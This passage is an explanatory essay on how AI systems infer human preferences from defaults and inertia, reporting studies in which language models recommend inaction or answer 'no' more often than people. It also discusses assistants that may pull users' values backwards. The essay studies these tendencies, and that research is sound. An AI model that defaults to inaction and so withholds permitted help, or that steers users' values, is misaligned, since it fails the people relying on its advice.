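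Now suppose that Alice thinks about the pile of newspapers in only one week out of a hundred. If she doesn't care about it and throws it out half the time when she thinks of it, the pile has a 95% chance of lasting ten weeks. If she dislikes it and would always throw it out when she thinks of it, the chance is still 90%. We can therefore infer almost nothing about what she wants from the fact that the pile is still there after ten weeks.

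The results also depend on how long a past the algorithm assumes. Shah and colleagues found that assuming a longer past strengthened the inference that Alice wanted to avoid breaking things, because she had passed up more chances to do so. It also weakened the inference that she wanted apples, since she had picked only two in all that time. Inertia would distort both kinds of inference. The longer Alice ignored the newspapers, the more she would seem to value them. Similarly, putting off a form for longer would make her seem to care less about what it would change.

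The method works better when a state of the world could not have come about without effort. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards, which somebody must have cared about because it takes effort to build. Checking for effort also separates the Germans who signed up as organ donors from the Austrians who were registered by law. An algorithm could make this distinction if its model allowed for people who never consider the alternatives.

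Until then, a robot that wrongly protects old newspapers is arguably better than one that wrongly throws them out, since only the second mistake is irreversible. That caution is less attractive when the status quo harms someone, such as an applicant whose caseworker has never changed the software's schedule. Shah and colleagues suggest that when the inferred reward conflicts with an instruction, the robot could tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what she wants.

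## Language models and human inertia

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which learn from people in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it, often by rewarding the answers that human raters or other AI systems prefer. Both the text and the ratings reflect people's habits and procedures as well as their values, so a model could learn to favour leaving things as they are even if no one intended it to.

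### A preference for inaction

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that language models endorse inaction in moral dilemmas more often than people do, whether or not acting means breaking a moral rule. Their first study compared 285 Americans with four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). Both groups responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and to nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

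The group problems give an idea of the size of the effect. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it didn't. If inaction pulls equally hard in both cases, the noisy-choice model gives

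D − k = 0

D + k = 4.9

so D and k are both about 2.4. By this estimate the models valued altruism more than people did and also had a strong pull towards inaction. Someone who saw only the problems where altruism meant doing nothing would have credited them with almost perfect altruism. The estimate is rough, because the pull may have been unequal.

Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, found the same preference for inaction. The second used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. The studies also found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. When the researchers reversed a question, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the models' differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. A user could therefore get opposite advice by asking "Should I stay in the meeting?" instead of "Should I leave the meeting to help?"

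### Why inaction and defaults are different

People who dislike acting tend to keep defaults, but people also keep them for other reasons, such as trust in whoever set them. Inaction doesn't always preserve the existing arrangement. If a lease ends unless the tenant renews it, a tenant who likes things as they are has to act, while one who dislikes acting may lose the flat. *CogBias* (2026) credits Ritov and Baron with experimentally separating the dislike of acting from the preference for the existing arrangement in 1992.

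A language model answering a dilemma faces no default of its own. It has to produce an answer, and "yes" takes no more effort than "no". When it recommends inaction, it is recommending that a person in the story do nothing. That recommendation may express a moral view, since many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for a preference for inaction by reversing what happens if nobody acts. In one example, a driver has hit a deer and left it suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the model has to say whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless stopped, and the model has to say whether to stop the friend. A model that cares only about the outcome for the deer should recommend acting in exactly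 one version, because inaction leaves the deer alive in the first and lets the friend kill it in the second.

These answers correspond to the groups in the pension research. A model that recommends inaction both times behaves like a default-follower, one that recommends action both times behaves like a defier, and one that recommends the same outcome both times behaves like a consistent chooser. Pension researchers had to assume there were no defiers, but Lee and colleagues could give the same model both versions and count all three groups. The table shows the percentage of dilemmas in each group for eight of their 13 models.

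| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2 | 2.3 | 72.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | 85.3 |

Defiers are common in some models. Gemini 2.0 Flash looks almost free of bias in the first column, but it recommended intervening in both versions of nearly a quarter of the dilemmas. Within each of the three model families that Lee and colleagues compared, larger models recommended inaction in both versions less often than smaller ones did.

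The figures in the first column are higher than they would be for typical dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer 657 pairs as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept the 218 on which it reached opposing conclusions. The eight models in the main test recommended inaction both times in 30% of these dilemmas on average, compared with 17% in a random sample of all 657.

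A more serious problem is that inaction was always the "no" answer, so a model that tends to say "no" will appear to favour inaction. The researchers could check this by also asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "yes" means doing nothing. Even a real preference for inaction need not be a mistake. Someone who believes it is not her place to decide the deer's fate could answer "no" to both of the original questions and defend both answers on reflection.

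Some of the preference seems to depend on how the model arrives at its answer. When Lee and colleagues told the eight models to think step by step, the average share of dilemmas in which they chose inaction both times fell from 30% to 14%. About half of that fall came from dilemmas in which the models now favoured the same outcome both times, and the rest from dilemmas in which they now intervened both times. Telling the models to give a tentative answer and then imagine the situation with the default reversed raised the share to 57%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that commits to inaction early uses its later reasoning to justify that choice.

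These tests don't show how an AI agent treats a preset option when it fills in a form for someone. Suppose an agent is booking a hotel on a website that has preselected cancellation insurance. It may leave the box ticked because it takes the tick as a recommendation, or because its user said nothing about insurance and it is trying to avoid exceeding its instructions. A researcher could repeat the same request while randomly varying whether the box starts ticked, and compare the results with those from a form that requires an answer. Repeating the test after the user has said that she never buys insurance would help distinguish caution from inertia, because a cautious agent would then untick the box.

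### What "yes" and "no" measure in models from 2026

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral answers could change when only the labels changed, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements did not hold up.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) examined the causes of such changes in ten models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. A model's "yes" may reflect agreement with the statement, a bias towards the word "yes" or a bias towards whichever option comes first. To separate these, Huang asked both whether the model approved of an action and whether it opposed it, swapped the order of the options, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The study used 20 dilemmas and about 1.35 million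 answers.

On a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a pull of 0.91 towards "no" when "yes" came first. The word accounted for 0.70 of this and its position for 0.21. Once Huang had balanced out both, the model had no clear tendency to agree or disagree. By contrast, reversing the question barely changed the answers of GPT-5.6 Luna without extended reasoning, so it would have passed a simple test. But with neutral labels, Luna had a pull of 0.42 towards agreeing with whatever statement the question contained. All of these pulls were small for Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting.

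The tendency to say "no" that Cheung and colleagues found is therefore not a fixed feature of language models. Huang did not measure the preference for inaction, so these results don't show whether the 2026 models share it. Huang let models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the decisions. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored, and the decisions closely matched the models' numerical ratings of the same options. Researchers could test for a preference for inaction by putting Lee and colleagues' paired dilemmas to models in this way, which would avoid confusing "no" with inaction.

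### Text that describes what people usually do

Models could pick up inertia from their training text. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, explain that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns of word use in their training data. If the employees in most stories about pension forms leave the form alone, a model will learn that this is what employees do.

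Some evidence shows that models learn a good deal about human behaviour from text. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a dataset of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants. Base models, which have only been pretrained, predicted participants' responses better than fine-tuned versions of the same models. The January 2026 working paper *Behavioral Economics of AI* found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like responses in tasks about preferences.

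However, predicting inertia is different from recommending it. A model may predict that most people never change their pension contribution and still advise a user to raise hers. It is reasonable to conjecture that models turn common behaviour into advice, but the best evidence about the preference for inaction suggests that it arises at a later stage of training.

### Ratings by people who follow guidelines

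Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The base model showed no strong preference for inaction or for "no", and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases, which suggests that pretraining text alone did not produce them.

Cheung and colleagues describe this only as "some evidence" that fine-tuning is responsible. The comparison covers one family of models, and a base model hasn't learned to answer questions, so its answers may be too erratic for a bias to show. Fine-tuning also doesn't determine how strong the bias is. In Lee and colleagues' test, one chatbot version of Llama 3.1 recommended inaction both times in 49% of dilemmas, while another of a different size did so in 11%.

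It is unclear which part of fine-tuning causes the bias. Raters usually compare two answers, neither of which is preset, so a default can't influence them directly. But if their written guidelines require them to mark down answers that could lead to harm, they may favour "don't get involved" over "report your colleague", because an answer that recommends action is easier to blame if things go wrong. The raters would then be following instructions, much like the people who waited at a pretend red light, and a model trained on their ratings would treat those instructions as a moral priority. Raters may equally believe that a chatbot should be slow to recommend drastic steps to strangers, in which case the bias partly reflects a value they hold.

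A developer could test whether the guidelines make a model favour inaction by having two groups of raters judge the same answers, one with the guidelines and one without, and fine-tuning a copy of the model on each set of ratings. If only the copy trained on the guided ratings favoured inaction, the guidelines would be the likely cause. This experiment is becoming harder to run on the systems people use, because developers increasingly replace human raters with AI judges. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports this shift in a review of 94 research papers. An AI judge that learned from earlier ratings could keep applying an old guideline after developers had dropped it, as an institutional routine can outlast everyone who had a view about it.

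### Answers that users accept without editing

The third possible route is the most speculative. Suppose a charity caseworker uses an AI assistant to draft letters to applicants, and the company that makes it counts every letter sent unchanged as a success. The draft works like a default. If she sends a letter that tells an applicant to wait three months, she may agree with the delay, or she may have 40 letters to send and no time to edit them. Either way, an assistant trained on the letters she accepts will learn to write more like it. Her edits would be better evidence of what she wants, but hurried users make few of them.

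An assistant that learns in this way could also slow down changes in its user's values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, explore this with a mathematical model. Each person's values move towards those that suit her changing circumstances, while her assistant pulls her back towards its picture of her, which it builds from her past. Let α be the strength of the assistant's pull and λ the speed at which it updates its picture. Without social influence and random changes, and with circumstances changing at a steady rate, their equations imply that her values lag behind by

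1 + α/λ

times as much as they would without the assistant. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.05, the lag is five times as long. If the assistant updates four times as fast, it is only twice as long.

In Tomašev and colleagues' model, people use an assistant more when it agrees with them. A user and her assistant can therefore go on agreeing while both fall behind changing circumstances, and her frequent use of it would look like satisfaction. The work relies on equations and simulations, so how strongly real assistants influence their users is unknown. The model also assumes that some set of values best suits the circumstances, which makes resistance to change look like a failure even when a person has good reason to resist.

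### Learning from a few choices or from instructions

Despite these risks, an AI system can learn more about what a person wants from her past choices than from her own account. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults choose between two lotteries 13 times. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and made 13 new choices. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 saw a participant's first 13 choices, another saw only the written instructions, and both tried to predict the new choices.

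The copy given past choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the copy given the instructions. A copy with no information about the participant was right 65% of the time, so the instructions provided about two thirds of the improvement that the choices did. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions, provided they came from the more difficult questions. Results varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with no difference for the rest. Participants were poor at telling which would work better for them.

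The instructions did worse mainly because people struggled to write informative ones. When Claude described each participant's preferences based on their first 13 choices, another copy of Claude that read only this description was right 73% of the time. Words can therefore express these preferences about as well as choices do.

Ellis and Huang describe no preset option. Participants had to pick one of two lotteries each time, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about inertia. It supports learning from active choices.

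With a default, the same measure of success could reward the wrong agent. Suppose a woman prefers lottery B, but the website preselects A in both rounds and she leaves it selected nine times out of ten. An agent that learns from her choices will predict A and be scored as right 90% of the time, while one that follows her statement "I prefer B" will be scored as right only 10% of the time, even though B is what she wants. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that agents are hard to evaluate when stated and revealed preferences diverge, because the person's true preference may be unclear.

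Developers also have to decide what an agent should do when a user's past choices conflict with her written instructions. When Ellis and Huang gave agents choices and instructions that pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. If most of a user's recorded choices are defaults, an agent would make fewer mistakes by giving more weight to her instructions.

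### Replacing preferences with richer accounts of value

Some researchers think that AI systems should not treat preferences as the target at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), criticises what it calls the "preferentist" approach. As Smart and colleagues summarise it, this approach assumes that preferences adequately represent people's values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that training AI on preference data is a sound way to make it safe. Smart and colleagues found that most of the 94 papers they reviewed never define values and use preferences instead.

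Without the first assumption, a developer could no longer infer a person's values from the defaults she keeps, even if keeping them did express a preference. Without the second, the developer could not assume that an employee who follows a workplace routine is maximising anything. She may be doing what her role requires, and the developer would have to ask whether the routine is a good one.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a list of preferences mixes values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. The paper proposes that AI systems use "thick models of value", which would record what a person cares about, why, and how it relates to her other values. The systems would represent shared norms separately.

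Such a model would not count a default entry on a donor register as evidence of generosity without some sign of the reason behind it. It could record that one woman left her entry alone because she wants to help patients and another because she trusts her family to decide. If two nurses check every dose together, it would record the double check as a norm and patient safety as the value that justifies it. If a new machine made the second check pointless, an AI system with this model could suggest dropping the routine while still protecting patients.

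This approach loses some advantages of using preferences. Companies can record choices cheaply and in huge numbers, but they usually have to ask for reasons. People often explain their choices badly, as Ellis and Huang's participants did, or invent reasons for their habits, as the popcorn eaters seem to have done. A developer can check a model of preferences against later choices, but it is less obvious what observation would show that a model had misclassified a social pressure as a value. In their own comparison of the approaches, Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

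Somebody also has to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues point out that economists who try to remove mistakes from preferences rely on outside judgements about which choices are mistakes. Their own approach needs similar judgements to tell a value from a passing fad. They argue that it is better to state these judgements openly, and that restricting what counts as a value doesn't require telling people which values to hold. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't settle borderline cases such as a nurse's loyalty to the way her ward has always worked, which may be a value, a habit or both.

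Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, question whether values exist before an AI system starts to learn them. They divide preferences into four layers (momentary wants, practical goals, personal commitments and abstract values) and argue that people form and revise all four through experience, including their use of technology. They want developers to govern how an AI system changes people's preferences, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and are not manipulated into them.

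On this view, a default helps shape a person's values, and its designer is responsible for its effects. The trials with advance directives, in which patients stood by whichever answer the form had preset, show why Kanwal and Tran need both conditions. The second condition requires judging when a helpful suggestion becomes manipulation, which can't be determined from the patients' own satisfaction.
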